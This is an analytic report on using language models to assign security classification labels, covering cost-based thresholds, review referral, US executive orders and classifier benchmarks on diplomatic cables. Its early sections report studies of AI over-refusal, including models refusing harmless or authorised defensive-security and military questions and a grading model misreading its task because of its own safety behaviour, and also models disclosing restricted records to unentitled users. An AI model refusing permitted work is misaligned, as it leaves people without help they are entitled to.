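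Models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave 21 openly downloadable models harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. Models that refused more of these questions were no better at resisting harmful ones (the correlation was −0.03). However, *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 32 models that found a correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal. The two studies tested different models, and Al Hasan and Biswas included small regional models that did badly on both measures, which may explain some of the gap. If Al Hasan and Biswas are right, an agency can avoid over-refusal by choosing another model, without giving up protection against misuse.

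*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when a request said that the user had authorisation. They refused 21.8% of these requests, but only 13.7% of the same requests when the researchers removed the mention of authorisation. A labelling system would naturally start with a statement that it is authorised to handle classified material, so its designers should check whether this makes the model refuse more often.

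Military questions produce even higher refusal rates. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that 31 public models flatly refused between 26% and 98% of 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The researchers work for a company that builds military models. The veterans picked questions they expected models to refuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary military work.

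The researchers also had a problem that is more relevant to labelling. When they first asked a model to sort the other models' responses into categories such as "refuses" and "deflects", it often marked complete answers as refusals, typically because the unsafe content had triggered its own safety behaviour and it misunderstood the task. They got round this by sending the model only responses that contained phrases such as "I can't". They gave no error rate, but safety training did cause errors in a classification task here, even though nobody had asked the classifier for anything dangerous.

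The other results bear on labelling only indirectly. A model that refuses to answer leaves the document unlabelled. If the system then treats every unlabelled document as sensitive, over-refusal becomes over-labelling. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traced a significant share of over-refusal to stock refusal phrases in the training data, which make models more sensitive to superficial cues. It is not yet known whether that sensitivity also affects a model choosing between Confidential and Secret.

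The closest measurement of a tilt in labels comes from privacy. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, had 13 models and 677 people rate 250 texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The models averaged 2.6 and the people 2.4, which suggests a slight tendency to over-label. But the smallest models were responsible for it:

| Rater | Average rating |
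|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 3.2 |
| People | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 |

The seven proprietary models averaged about 2.3, slightly below the people. But all seven rated posts from a mental health forum at least as private, on average, as people did, while most rated tweets as less private. The models may have paid more attention to the topic, or people may have disagreed more, so that their ratings averaged out towards the middle. The raters were members of the public judging personal texts, so the study doesn't show how a model would compare with a trained classifier reading a cable. Still, it doesn't support the idea that capable models generally over-label. The results are more worrying for agencies that want to run a very small model on their own computers.

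### When the user wants a lower label

A model trained to be helpful might also lower a label too readily when a user asks. An analyst who wants to send a briefing to an ally, for example, has a reason to ask.

The closest evidence concerns access to records. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tested whether models would follow a company's access rules when answering questions about its data. Several models often gave restricted information to people who weren't entitled to it, and Llama 3.3 did so almost every time on malicious questions. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) used the same test on later models. Its scale gives the worst grade both for disclosing restricted data and for denying access to someone who is entitled to it, so a bad average doesn't show whether a model discloses too much or too little.

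None of these experiments had a user argue about a label. A simple test would be to give a model the same paragraphs with a neutral request, a request for a lower label and a request for a higher one, and count how many labels change. But the model shouldn't ignore the user altogether either. If the analyst says that the kingdom has now officially announced its tariff position, that may be true, and it would bear on the label for paragraph 2. The model would need some way to check the claim, such as access to the announcement. Users could also push for a higher label. For example, an official who wants to hide an embarrassing memo could ask for Secret, and a compliant model would also write the justification.

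## How should the cost of each error decide the label?

Officials who fear leaks and developers who reward recall both treat under-labelling as the worse error, usually without saying how much worse. How much worse it is determines how sure a labeller should be before restricting a paragraph. If a missed secret does twenty times as much harm as a needless restriction, the labeller should restrict any paragraph with more than about a 5% chance of being sensitive. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

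### The harm on each side

The harm from under-labelling comes quickly and is usually permanent. A former official quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, warned that careless release could ruin methods of breaking into computers, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. In the invented cable, releasing paragraph 3 could get the clerk killed. Releasing paragraph 2 would do less harm, and much less once the two governments had signed the tariff agreement.

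The harm from over-labelling is more spread out. The 9/11 Commission found that overclassification had hindered information sharing. In a passage that Amey quoted to Congress, the Commission also wrote that "no one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information". When an analyst needlessly marks a briefing Secret, the person harmed is a colleague at another agency who never sees the briefing.

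Secrecy also costs money. The government spent $16.2 billion on security classification in the 2015 fiscal year, and contractors and other outside bodies spent another $1.3 billion, according to ISOO figures in Amey's testimony. The government's spending averages about $300 for each of the roughly 55 million decisions that agencies reported a year later. But this average is a poor guide to the cost of one more label, because an agency pays for its secure rooms, clearances and networks whether or not an analyst marks another paragraph.

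Needless secrecy can also keep people from correcting a mistake. In 2003, amid heightened warnings about hijackings, US air marshal Robert MacLean received a text message saying that the Transportation Security Administration would cut air marshal coverage. The message was not marked as sensitive. After superiors told him to drop the matter, he contacted a reporter, and the government conceded that the plan was a mistake. The agency fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive information, and formally labelled the message sensitive four months later. He eventually won his case in the Supreme Court. The message was arguably sensitive, since it showed which flights would be unprotected, but disclosing it seems to have done more good than harm.

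Goitein and Shapiro argued that classification prevented a timely public debate about torture and warrantless wiretapping. The debate began after both programmes were in place, and it had to rely on leaks.

A restriction can be lifted later, but by then the information may be worth less. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) announced a release on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, after the board had pressed for it for nearly two decades. If the records should have come out sooner, which the release doesn't prove, people who wanted to learn from them in 2006 lost twenty years in which they could have done so.

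Finally, people who often see material marked as secret when it needs no protection may reasonably start to take the mark less seriously. Amey made a similar point to Congress, but gave no measurement of the effect. For example, the US Navy kept a wartime report called "Shark Attacks on Human Beings" classified until 1958, although it included an article from a 1916 museum magazine.

### The break-even probability

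Let p be the probability that a paragraph is sensitive. Let C_under be the cost of releasing a sensitive paragraph and C_over the cost of restricting a harmless one, and suppose that correct labels cost nothing. Releasing the paragraph then has an expected cost of p × C_under, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. Restricting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under,

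which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If under-labelling costs 20 and over-labelling costs 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. Only the ratio matters, so costs of $20,000 and $1,000 would give the same threshold.

This rule produces a lot of over-labelling. If 100 paragraphs each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, the rule restricts all of them, about 90 needlessly, at a total cost of 90. Releasing them all would expose about ten sensitive paragraphs, at a total cost of 200. Some of the over-labelling that auditors find could therefore come from a sensible weighing of risks.

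But officials don't necessarily weigh errors by their cost to the public. An official who could lose a career over a leak, but faces no penalty for a needless restriction, has a C_over close to zero. The threshold is then also close to zero, so the official restricts nearly everything. Goitein and Shapiro's proposals would change these private costs by protecting derivative classifiers from punishment for leaving ambiguous information unclassified, and by paying small cash awards to people who successfully challenge a label.

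### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A labeller can also abstain and pass the paragraph to a reviewer. Suppose that a review costs r and that the reviewer is always right. Releasing is the cheapest choice when p × C_under is below r, and restricting is the cheapest when (1 − p) × C_over is below r. The labeller should therefore

- release if p < r / C_under,
- restrict if p > 1 − r / C_over,
- and refer everything in between.

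This is a version of Chow's rule. When all mistakes are equally bad, the rule needs only one cut-off for the probability that the model's best guess is right. Sensitivity labelling needs two because some mistakes are worse than others.

With costs of 20 for under-labelling, 1 for over-labelling and 0.3 for review, the labeller should release below 0.015 and restrict above 0.70. Here is how that works for three paragraphs of the cable, with made-up probabilities:

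| Paragraph | p | Cost of releasing | Cost of restricting | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opening hours | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.3 | Release |
| 4, crown prince | 0.30 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.3 | Refer |
| 3, the clerk | 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Restrict |

Without a reviewer, the labeller would restrict the paragraph about the crown prince, although it is probably harmless. The State Department had to choose similar cut-offs when it used a model to sort its cables.

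The cut-offs move when the costs change:

| Under-labelling | Over-labelling | Review | Threshold without review | Release below | Restrict above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.060 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.015 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

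The cost of under-labelling affects only the lower cut-off, and the cost of over-labelling affects only the upper one. Two officials who disagree about how bad a leak would be can therefore still agree on which paragraphs to restrict without review. The band between the cut-offs narrows as the cost of review rises, and in the worked example it disappears once that cost exceeds about 0.95.

The costs are easier to judge in staff time. If a review takes ten minutes and costs 0.3 units, then one unit is about 33 minutes, and a leak that costs 20 units is equivalent to only about eleven hours of work. That might be about right for an embarrassing remark, but it is far too low for the clerk's life. If exposing the clerk cost 100,000 units, the labeller could release a paragraph without review only if its chance of exposing the clerk was below three in a million, which is too small for any ordinary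 test of a model to establish.

If the reviewer misses one sensitive paragraph in ten, some leaks still get through, and a review costs 0.3 + 0.1 × 20p, or 0.3 + 2p. The upper cut-off then falls from 0.70 to about 0.23. The labeller should therefore restrict the paragraph about the crown prince, at a cost of 0.70, rather than send it to this reviewer, at a cost of 0.90.

### When the probability is wrong

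All of this assumes that p is right. Suppose a model gives each paragraph in a group a 1% chance of being sensitive, but 5% of them are. The model releases them at an average cost of 1 each, when a review would have cost 0.3. A model can also overestimate p. The model trained on a collection that was half sensitive gave a paragraph a 90% chance when the right figure was about 14%. It would restrict that paragraph at an expected cost of 0.86, when referring it for review would have cost 0.3.

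Mistakes near the lower cut-off are the hardest to detect. If a model gives each of 500 paragraphs a 1% chance of being sensitive, about five should be sensitive. If a tester finds eight, the model may be understating the risk, or the difference may be due to chance.

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested a rule of this kind on 47,837 IT help desk requests. For each request, a program could choose one of eight queues or leave the decision to a person. A correct choice cost 0, a wrong one cost 5 and leaving the decision to a person cost 1. With those costs, the program should choose the queue itself only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

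One program, a simple statistical classifier that used the words in each ticket, got 15.3% wrong when it routed every ticket, at an average cost of 0.763. Gupta then tried several cut-offs on a separate set of tickets and chose the one with the lowest cost. On the test tickets, this reduced the wrong choices to 3.5% of all tickets and the average cost to 0.472. The chosen cut-off was a confidence of 0.60, well below the theoretical 0.80. Routing tickets scored between 0.60 and 0.70 costs less than referring them only if the classifier is right on at least 80% of them, so its confidence scores must have been too low.

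GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the opposite fault. When Gupta gave it examples, its confidence score was 1.000 for every ticket, but only 45.9% of its answers were right. Trusting those scores would have meant letting the model route every ticket, at an average cost of about 2.7, compared with 1 for sending every ticket to a person. Gupta corrected the scores using tickets with known answers, which turned every 1.000 into 0.480. The rule then sent every ticket to a person, which lowered the average cost to 1. But because the corrected scores were all the same, they still could not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

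Gupta's models were small and received queue names without definitions, so their accuracy is a poor indicator of what current models could do with a classification guide. The result about costs is more general. In 14 of the 16 cost combinations Gupta tried, a tuned policy cost less than both routing everything and referring everything. An agency could run the same comparison with its own documents and costs to find out whether abstention is worth the trouble.

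### More than two labels

The same method works for several levels, but it needs a cost for each combination of true level and assigned label. This table uses invented costs and leaves out Top Secret to keep it small:

| True level | Labelled Unclassified | Labelled Confidential | Labelled Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Confidential | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Secret | 50 | 15 | 0 |

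The labeller multiplies each cost in a column by the probability of that row's level, adds up the results, and picks the column with the lowest total. Suppose the paragraph about the kingdom's tariff position has a 10% chance of being Unclassified, a 60% chance of being Confidential and a 30% chance of being Secret. The average cost is 21 for labelling it Unclassified, 4.6 for Confidential and 0.8 for Secret. Secret has the lowest average cost, even though the paragraph is twice as likely to be Confidential. If the cost of a review is 0.3, a reviewer should decide, because that is lower than the cost of any label.

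Confidential would be the best guess here if we scored only for accuracy. An accuracy score treats marking a Secret paragraph Unclassified as no worse than marking it Confidential. A developer who trains a model for accuracy is in effect using a cost table that gives every wrong label the same cost.

### The costs inside an F2 score

Researchers who rank models by F2 have also chosen a cost ratio, perhaps without noticing. If a model catches H sensitive items, misses M and raises A false alarms,

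F2 = 5H / (5H + 4M + A).

Marking one more item as sensitive adds 1 to the bottom of the F2 fraction whether or not the item is sensitive, and adds 5 to the top if it is. In a large collection, this raises the score on average when the item's probability of being sensitive is more than F2/5. This threshold doesn't depend only on the 4-to-1 weighting of misses to false alarms, because catching a sensitive item also increases H.

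The threshold therefore depends on how good the model is. At an F2 of 0.9 it is 0.18, which corresponds to treating a miss as about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At an F2 of 0.5 it is 0.10, and the ratio is nine to one. The weaker the model, the more it can raise its score by restricting things. There is no obvious reason why a leak should do more harm, relative to a needless restriction, when the model is worse.

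An agency that considers missing a sensitive paragraph 20 times as bad as wrongly marking a harmless one would do better to add up the costs directly. In the first example of 10,000 paragraphs, the model missed 40 sensitive paragraphs and wrongly marked 160 harmless ones, for a total cost of 960. Labelling everything harmless would cost 4,000, and labelling everything sensitive would cost 9,800. The same calculation changes the verdict on the system that Zainab, Khan and colleagues built to raise recall. In an archive of 10,000 documents where 2% are sensitive, the extra sensitive documents it finds would reduce the cost by about 280, but its extra false alarms would add about 300, so the total cost would rise slightly.

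### Rules for doubt in four executive orders

US presidents have also told officials what to do when they are unsure, and the instruction has changed several times:

| Order | Doubt about whether to classify | Doubt about the level |
|---|---|---|
| 12356 (Reagan, 1982) | Protect as classified until an authorised official decides, within 30 days | Protect at the higher level until then |
| 12958 (Clinton, 1995) | Do not classify | Use the lower level |
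| 13292 (Bush, 2003) | No rule | No rule |
| 13526 (Obama, 2009) | Do not classify | Use the lower level |

When officials doubted whether to classify information, Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (White House, 1982) only told them to safeguard it until an original classification authority decided, within thirty days. It had no rule for an authority who was still unsure at the deadline. Yet people often describe the order as telling officials to classify when in doubt. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009), a report for Congress, described it as directing them to "err on the side of classification". Schroeder (1982), in *An Overview of Executive Order 12356*, a guest article in a Justice Department newsletter, described the order's changes as a way to protect information better "without increasing the quantity of classified information".

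Clinton's White House, in *Executive Order 12958* (1995), reversed the direction. It also replaced "reasonable doubt" with "significant doubt", which Kosar noted the order never explained. Bush's White House, in *Executive Order 13292* (2003), deleted both rules without replacing them, so for six years an official in doubt had no instruction either way.

Obama's order brought back Clinton's wording and is still in force. The Congressional Research Service (2025) relied on it in a December overview of how agencies declassify intelligence.

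The current rule seems to conflict with the cost-based threshold. Suppose "significant doubt" means at least a 30% chance that the information is harmless. An official should then leave a paragraph unclassified unless it is more than 70% likely to need protection. That threshold minimises expected cost only if over-labelling is more than twice as bad as under-labelling, which few officials would accept. The same conflict arises in choosing between Confidential and Secret for the tariff paragraph. The order's rule favours Confidential, but that label has a lower expected cost than Secret only if the cost of labelling a Secret paragraph Confidential is below about 2.3. The table sets that cost at 15.

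One explanation is that the legal test already allows for risk. Information qualifies as classified if its disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause damage, so a paragraph might well qualify if releasing it had a one-in-ten chance of getting someone killed. Then p is the probability that the paragraph meets the test, and C_under should be the average harm from releasing paragraphs that meet it, including the many that would do no harm. Using the worst case for C_under would count the risk twice. The rule may also be meant to offset officials' habit of over-labelling.

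However, the rule is a weak counterweight. According to the text ISOO publishes, it creates no rights a court can enforce. Goitein and Shapiro listed it among the order's limits on secrecy, but said that in practice such limits "too often fall by the wayside".

The rule also appears in the part of the order about original classification, so it applies to officials with that authority. All four orders set a different procedure for other staff. An employee who creates information and believes it needs classification must protect it and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it, which has 30 days to decide. This is close to the middle band of Chow's rule, and it is why the Commerce Department can tell staff in its guide to treat unlisted items as classified for the time being. A model has no original classification authority, so it is more like that employee. It should refer the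 decision when new information seems sensitive, and recognising those cases is a separate problem.

### Who sets the costs?

The current order gives officials very little room to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy. An original classifier considers whether disclosure could cause damage, but does not have to consider the drawbacks of restricting the information. Officials can weigh the two only at declassification. Even then, information that still meets the standard normally stays classified, but in "exceptional cases" an agency head or senior agency official may release it if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Kosar traced this balancing test to President Carter's 1978 order. Reagan dropped it and Clinton restored it.

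In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested that officials could also consider the cost of protection and the public benefit of release when they classify information. Amey asked Congress to put such factors into law. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued that Congress should set the classification rules itself, because presidents have set nearly all of them by executive order and have created too many secrets. It also proposed fining the leaders of agencies that habitually over-label, so that those leaders would bear a C_over themselves.

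The agencies know most about what a leak would do, so they have a strong claim to set C_under. They have a much weaker claim to set C_over, since most of the harm from needless restriction falls on other agencies, Congress and the public. The developer should not set either value. A programmer who sets a cut-off at 0.05 is treating a leak as 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, which is a policy decision. The official who approves a classification guide could set both values for each subject in it, and an outside body such as ISOO could review them.

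Many people would object that nobody can put a price on a source's life or on a public debate that never took place. Even the financial costs are uncertain. GAO identified a little over $350 million in costs directly tied to classified information in 1992. That is a small fraction of the later $16.2 billion figure, partly because GAO left out billions in wider security spending. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, there are still no reliable figures for the system's cost.

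An agency can't avoid weighing one error against the other, even though the objection is right about prices. If its staff restrict paragraphs with a 5% chance of being sensitive and release those with a 4% chance, they are treating a leak as between 19 and 24 times as bad as a needless restriction, whether or not anyone has written that down. An official who can't name a price may still be able to say how many harmless paragraphs they would restrict to keep one sensitive paragraph from getting out. A rough answer is often enough, because any ratio between 10 and 100 puts the threshold without review between about 1% and 9%. A paragraph whose chance of being sensitive is outside that range gets the same label whichever of those ratios the agency uses.

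The objection is harder to answer when a single figure has to cover very different harms. An average cost for leaked embassy cables would be far too high for the remark about the crown prince and far too low for the clerk. Harms also don't simply add up, since one released date may be useless to a foreign security service until it has three others to compare it with. An agency could reduce the averaging problem by setting separate costs for different subjects. For human sources, it would probably do better to set no threshold for release and have a person decide, however low the model's estimate is.

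## How well do models reproduce the labels that officials gave?

A rule that weighs errors by how serious they are is only useful if the labeller can tell sensitive text from harmless text. Researchers usually test this by giving a model documents that officials have already labelled and counting how often the model gives the same label. The official's label, called the reference label, counts as the correct answer even if the official was wrong. On US diplomatic cables, models that only have to choose between restricted and unrestricted now agree with the officials about nine times in ten. Models have done much worse on exemptions that depend on context, and there is very little evidence on whether they can choose between levels such as Confidential and Secret.

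### A million cables from the 1970s

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) tested classifiers on 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s. Officials had marked each one Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. Limited Official Use was a restriction below the classified levels, and the executive orders of the time did not define it.

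The team used only what an official would know before sending a cable, such as its text, subject line, topic codes, sender and recipient. The programs were simple by current standards. They counted words, mostly ignoring their order, and seven statistical classifiers then voted on each cable. The results depended heavily on where the team drew the line:

| What the classifier had to separate | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
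|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified from all three restricted labels | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Unclassified and Limited Official Use from Confidential and Secret | 87% | 78% | 84% |
| Secret from everything else | 97% | 62% | 80% |
| Unclassified from Confidential and Secret, with Limited Official Use left out | 93% | 92% | 93% |

The 97% is the least impressive of these accuracies, because only 6% of the cables were Secret and the classifier missed 38% of those. The team also tried to predict all four labels at once, but reported only that recall and precision were low.

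Souza and colleagues summarised the first result as finding 90% of classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. That 11% is the share of flagged cables that were Unclassified. The classifier flagged 19% of all Unclassified cables. The 11% figure is lower because 62% of the cables in the collection were restricted. In an archive where 2% of documents are restricted, a classifier with the same 90% and 19% rates would produce a set of flagged documents of which about 9% were restricted.

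Some errors arose because the text alone didn't show why a cable was classified. One Secret cable from Cairo reported little more than that the embassy had booked two men into a hotel for a week and that someone would meet them on arrival. The men may have been on a sensitive mission, but nothing in the text explains the label. Other errors were in the database. The team found hundreds of wrongly entered records among the Unclassified cables that the classifier rated most likely to be classified. Two experts also reviewed the cables on which the classifier and the database disagreed, without seeing the labels, and their judgments matched the classifier's more often than the database's.

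The collection left out many of the most sensitive cables. Some were still withheld, and the text was missing for 22% of Secret cables, compared with 6.5% of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. We can't tell from these results how well the classifier would have done on the missing cables.

### Old records in the United Kingdom

British reviewers instead decide, often decades later, whether an exemption in the UK's Freedom of Information Act still justifies withholding a record. In *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review*, McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues (2014) tested whether a classifier could help, using 1,111 government records about international activities. Seventeen assessors, most of them experienced government reviewers, found 104 records that could harm international relations and 86 that contained sensitive personal information.

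A word-count classifier found only about 30% of the records that were sensitive for international relations and 56% of those that were sensitive for personal information. Its precision was 34% and 38%, respectively. The team's main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sensitive records and the share of harmless records that the classifier labels correctly. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, and the classifier scored 62% for international relations and 74% for personal information.

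The team then tried to supply some of the missing context by scoring each record on how delicate Britain's relations were with the countries it mentioned, and by counting the politicians and royals it mentioned. The better of these additions raised the score for international relations by less than one percentage point. Counting all personal names lowered both scores, probably because most mentions of a person reveal nothing private.

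The classifier had only about a hundred examples of each exemption to learn from, so the comparison with the US cables isn't entirely fair. But the task also seems harder. McDonald (2019) argued in *A Framework for Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* that sensitivity usually depends on what someone is saying and about whom, and that the words that signal it vary greatly between collections. By 2019, balanced accuracy had reached 70%, according to a comparison by Zainab and colleagues.

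The correct label can also change after a model is trained. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) gives the example of Brexit, which could make old British comments more sensitive because the government then had to negotiate with the European Union. A model trained on earlier decisions could not take this into account.

### Reading the answer off the page

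A test document can contain traces of its official marking, so a model can score well by finding those traces without learning what makes a document sensitive. This is called label leakage, which is unrelated to the leaking of documents. A model that relies on such traces would fail on a new draft, which has no marking yet.

Zainab and colleagues measured the effect in August 2026 with the WikiLeaks cables described earlier. They removed three kinds of trace: codes such as "(C)" at the start of paragraphs, sentences stating that the cable was classified, and standard notices about distribution. They kept words like "confidential" when these were part of the cable's subject, such as a confidentiality agreement.

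A simple classifier that weighs how often each word appears scored 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.26% on the cleaned collection. The markings may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers didn't say whether the raw test used the same 16,000 cables. But a near-perfect score from such a simple method is good evidence that it relied on markings that revealed the labels. Earlier studies of these cables didn't describe removing markings, so their scores are hard to interpret.

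Souza and colleagues didn't describe removing them either, and at least one of their mislabelled cables still showed its original marking. But they discarded all one-letter words, which would have removed most paragraph codes. Their score of 87% for separating Unclassified cables from the rest is also very close to the cleaned score here, so label leakage probably helped them much less.

On the cleaned cables, Zainab and colleagues compared three classifiers that count words with three small language models. The language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, date from 2018 to 2020 and take account of a word's context. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the cables and tested it on the rest, rotating until every cable had been in a test set:

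| Model | Type | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Language model | 89.14% | 86.66% | 92.21% |
| ELECTRA | Language model | 88.57% | 87.24% | 90.70% |
| Support vector machine | Word counts | 86.35% | 86.74% | 87.16% |
| Logistic regression | Word counts | 86.26% | 86.41% | 87.25% |
| RoBERTa | Language model | 85.85% | 86.57% | 86.45% |
| Naive Bayes | Word counts | 83.91% | 86.40% | 83.48% |

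Recall is almost the same for all six models. Of the 8,387 sensitive cables, BERT missed about 1,120 and logistic regression missed about 1,140. BERT wrongly labelled fewer harmless cables as sensitive, about 610 against 1,060. Reading words in context therefore prevented many false alarms but helped find hardly any more sensitive cables. Some of the missed cables may resemble the hotel booking in Cairo, with no sign in the text of why an official restricted them.

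The decimals in the scores make the ranking of the closest models look more certain than it is. BERT's published F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.43 points higher than ELECTRA's, but the paper reports an average lead of 2.40 points in its significance test.

### Other clues in the cables

The sensitive cables had a median length of 276 words and the harmless ones a median of 64. A model could therefore get many answers right by treating long cables as sensitive. Zainab and colleagues checked this with a classifier that used only length, and reported that its accuracy was "substantially lower" than that of the six models, but gave no figure. The models' accuracy of 86% to 89% would be much less impressive if the length classifier scored 75% than if it scored 55%. Testing the models on sensitive and harmless cables of equal length would show how well they do without this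 cue.

Some label leakage may also remain. The researchers checked their cleaning by looking at the 15 most telling words for each class and found no classification terms, but a check of so few words could miss rarer traces. In their follow-up paper, they attributed the benefit of reading a cable's last part to the "classification rationale found near the end of cables". If an official's reasons for classifying a cable are still in the text, a model can get part of the answer directly from them.

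The researchers also reduced seven official labels to two, which makes the test easier because confusing Confidential with Secret no longer counts as an error. The grouping is odd, though. It counts Limited Official Use as sensitive and For Official Use Only as harmless, although both restrict unclassified information, so a model that treated them alike would be wrong about one of them. Souza and colleagues found Limited Official Use so hard to separate that leaving it out raised accuracy from 87% to 93%.

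Finally, Souza and colleagues doubted that these cables were a random sample of diplomatic traffic, since the cables mentioned the Wrangel Islands more often than Russia. They cited an estimate that the cables WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011 made up only 5% or 6% of those written from 2005 to 2010. Repeating the test with a current language model is also a problem, because the model may have been trained on the same cables, markings included.

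### Combining several models

BERT processed only the first 256 tokens of each cable, or roughly 200 words, which left out the end of at least half of the sensitive ones. In September 2026 Zainab and colleagues tried to fix this with what they called a multi-agent system. Most of its agents are trained classifiers that pass numbers to each other, not language models that exchange text.

BERT and RoBERTa both read the beginning of the cable, and a small network sets the weight of each reading. BERT also reads the last 256 tokens. The system then adjusts its readings of the beginning and the end in light of each other, up to three times, before choosing a label. A separate program scores the entire cable, mainly by its vocabulary. If the two results conflict on a cable longer than 512 tokens, the small language model Phi-4-mini-reasoning decides the label, which happened for only 289 of the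 16,000 cables.

The system reached 90.72% accuracy, 92.01% recall and 90.46% precision without that last step. Adding the step raised recall to 93.54% and accuracy by another 0.6 points. The size of this final gain is doubtful. The rise in recall implies that the full system caught about 128 more sensitive cables, but the two versions gave different results on only 96 cables in the researchers' significance test, which used a separate run.

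The researchers also got much of the gain in recall with a simpler method, by training BERT alone to treat a missed sensitive cable as 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. This raised BERT's recall from 86.66% to 90.27% and lowered its precision from 92.21% to 88.98%. The combined system beat this version on both measures, but its lead in recall was smaller than its lead over the original BERT. The researchers didn't compare the combined system with a single model that reads the whole cable.

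The small language model was useful only under tight control. When the researchers gave it a few worked examples instead of a relevant passage from the cable, two versions labelled 40% and 12% of the disputed cables correctly, and one of them was strongly biased towards "sensitive".

### Opinions in the Clinton White House

Larooij and Graus gave language models a larger role in their May 2026 test, described earlier, which used models with no training on the task. The privilege for internal deliberation protects opinions and recommendations that officials give before a decision. It covers a suggestion to expand a volunteer programme to include child care, but not an estimate of how many prisoners improperly receive benefits.

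The test used 4,502 sentences from the files of two White House officials, of which 1,291 were deliberative. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, with Qwen3.5 9B, an openly available model small enough to run on an agency's own computer. They tried eight ways of asking:

- a plain question, known as a zero-shot prompt because it includes no examples;
- the question with five random examples and their correct labels;
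- the question with five examples that the model had got wrong when asked plainly;
- instructions to reason in steps, first about whether a decision was still open and then about whether the sentence expressed an opinion;
- those steps combined with five hard examples;
- a vote, in which the model answers, checks its answer, and breaks the tie if the two differ;
- a version with a predictor, a critic and a judge, all played by the same model;
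- that version with hard examples added.

This table shows the most informative combinations. The counts are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall. The last row shows a BERT classifier trained on this material by Branting and colleagues, who labelled the sentences.

| Model and method | Precision | Recall | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain question | 0.708 | 0.458 | 700 | 240 |
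| Qwen, hard examples | 0.646 | 0.615 | 500 | 440 |
| Qwen, steps | 0.542 | 0.746 | 330 | 810 |
| Qwen, steps and hard examples | 0.542 | 0.800 | 260 | 870 |
| Qwen, vote | 0.769 | 0.400 | 770 | 160 |
| Gemini, plain question | 0.554 | 0.808 | 250 | 840 |
| Gemini, hard examples | 0.652 | 0.637 | 470 | 440 |
| Gemini, steps and hard examples | 0.558 | 0.760 | 310 | 780 |
| BERT, trained | 0.730 | 0.710 | 370 | 340 |

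With the plain question, Gemini's recall was 0.808 and Qwen's was 0.458, but when both models had hard examples, their precision and recall were nearly the same. The original gap therefore seems to come more from how readily each model calls a sentence deliberative than from how well it distinguishes deliberative sentences from others.

Changing the prompt mostly traded off missed sentences against false alarms. With its best prompt for recall, Qwen found about 440 more deliberative sentences than with the plain question, but it also wrongly flagged about 630 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if missing a sentence is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding hard examples to the prompt raised Qwen's recall but lowered Gemini's, so an agency that changes its model would have to test its prompts again.

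A second opinion did not help much. Larooij and Graus looked at 1,538 cases in which the critic disagreed with the first answer and the judge chose the critic's answer. The change was right in 740 cases and wrong in 798. The critic was especially prone to labelling sentences as not deliberative, and 476 of the sentences it labelled this way were deliberative.

The older BERT classifier had the best balance between the two kinds of error, and made fewer of each than Gemini with hard examples. However, Branting and colleagues shuffled all the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so BERT could learn from other sentences in the same documents. This gave it an advantage, since Baron and colleagues had earlier found that scores shift when the training documents come from a different official or reviewer. On the batch of documents hardest for earlier classifiers, BERT's recall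 was 0.57 and a word-count classifier's was 0.60. With steps and hard examples, Qwen reached 0.754 and Gemini 0.827, with little change in precision. Language models may therefore be more useful when an agency has no labelled examples from the office whose files it needs to review.

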